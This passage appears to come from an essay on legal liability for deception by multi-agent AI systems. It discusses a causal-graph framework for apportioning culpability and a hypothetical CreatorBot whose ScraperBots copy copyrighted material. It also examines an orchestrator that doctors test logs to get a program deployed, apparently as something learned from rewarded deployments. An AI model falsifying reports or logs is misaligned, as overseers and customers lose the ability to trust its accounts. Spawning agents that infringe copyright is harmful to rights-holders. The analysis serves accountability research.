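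Automated attribution is therefore most useful for deciding where to look. An investigator can restore the system to its state just before a suspected step, guarantee deployment and run it from there. EMFA's final check is weaker because a language model only estimates what the correction would have done.

### From the agents to the people behind them

A court also needs to know which people are responsible. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots, because they are not legal persons. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can say the system has many legitimate uses.

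Mukherjee and Chang propose treating an AI system's observable characteristics as evidence about the people who shaped it, without making the system a legal person. They compare this with older legal fictions. In Roman law, a slave had no legal personality but could trade with a fund his master provided. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, and liable for other deals only up to the value of the fund.

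Their framework uses goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, predictive processing for foresight, and safety architecture for the standard of care. It combines these characteristics with the links between people and AI systems in a causal graph, which a court can use to apportion culpability among developers, fine-tuners (who adapt a model by further training), deployers and users.

Goal-directedness is a weak proxy for an intent to deceive unless the investigator also establishes what the goal was and whether the falsehood served it. An orchestrator that shortens logs to save space may pursue its goal as persistently as one that falsifies them to get a program deployed. The two behave differently when deployment is certain, so the behavioural test could help establish which goal the orchestrator had and whether the falsehood served it.

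A system's ability to predict false reports, used as a proxy for foresight, is more useful evidence where the law requires only knowledge, but it does not prove that the system predicted the false report in question. Safety architecture is mainly relevant to negligence. A company that never compares its subagents' reports with the test logs may have been careless even if every agent was honest.

The graph is useful because it keeps the agents separate and shows who supplied what to whom. But its links need careful reading, because an agent can contribute heavily to a deception without being culpable, like the honest subagent that summarised the doctored log.

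An investigator needs further evidence to trace a deception from an AI system to a person. If an orchestrator learned in training to doctor logs, rerunning it cannot show whether its developer wanted that result. The investigator would have to find out why the developer rewarded deployments, and whether anyone had warned the developer about false reports before the customer relied on one.
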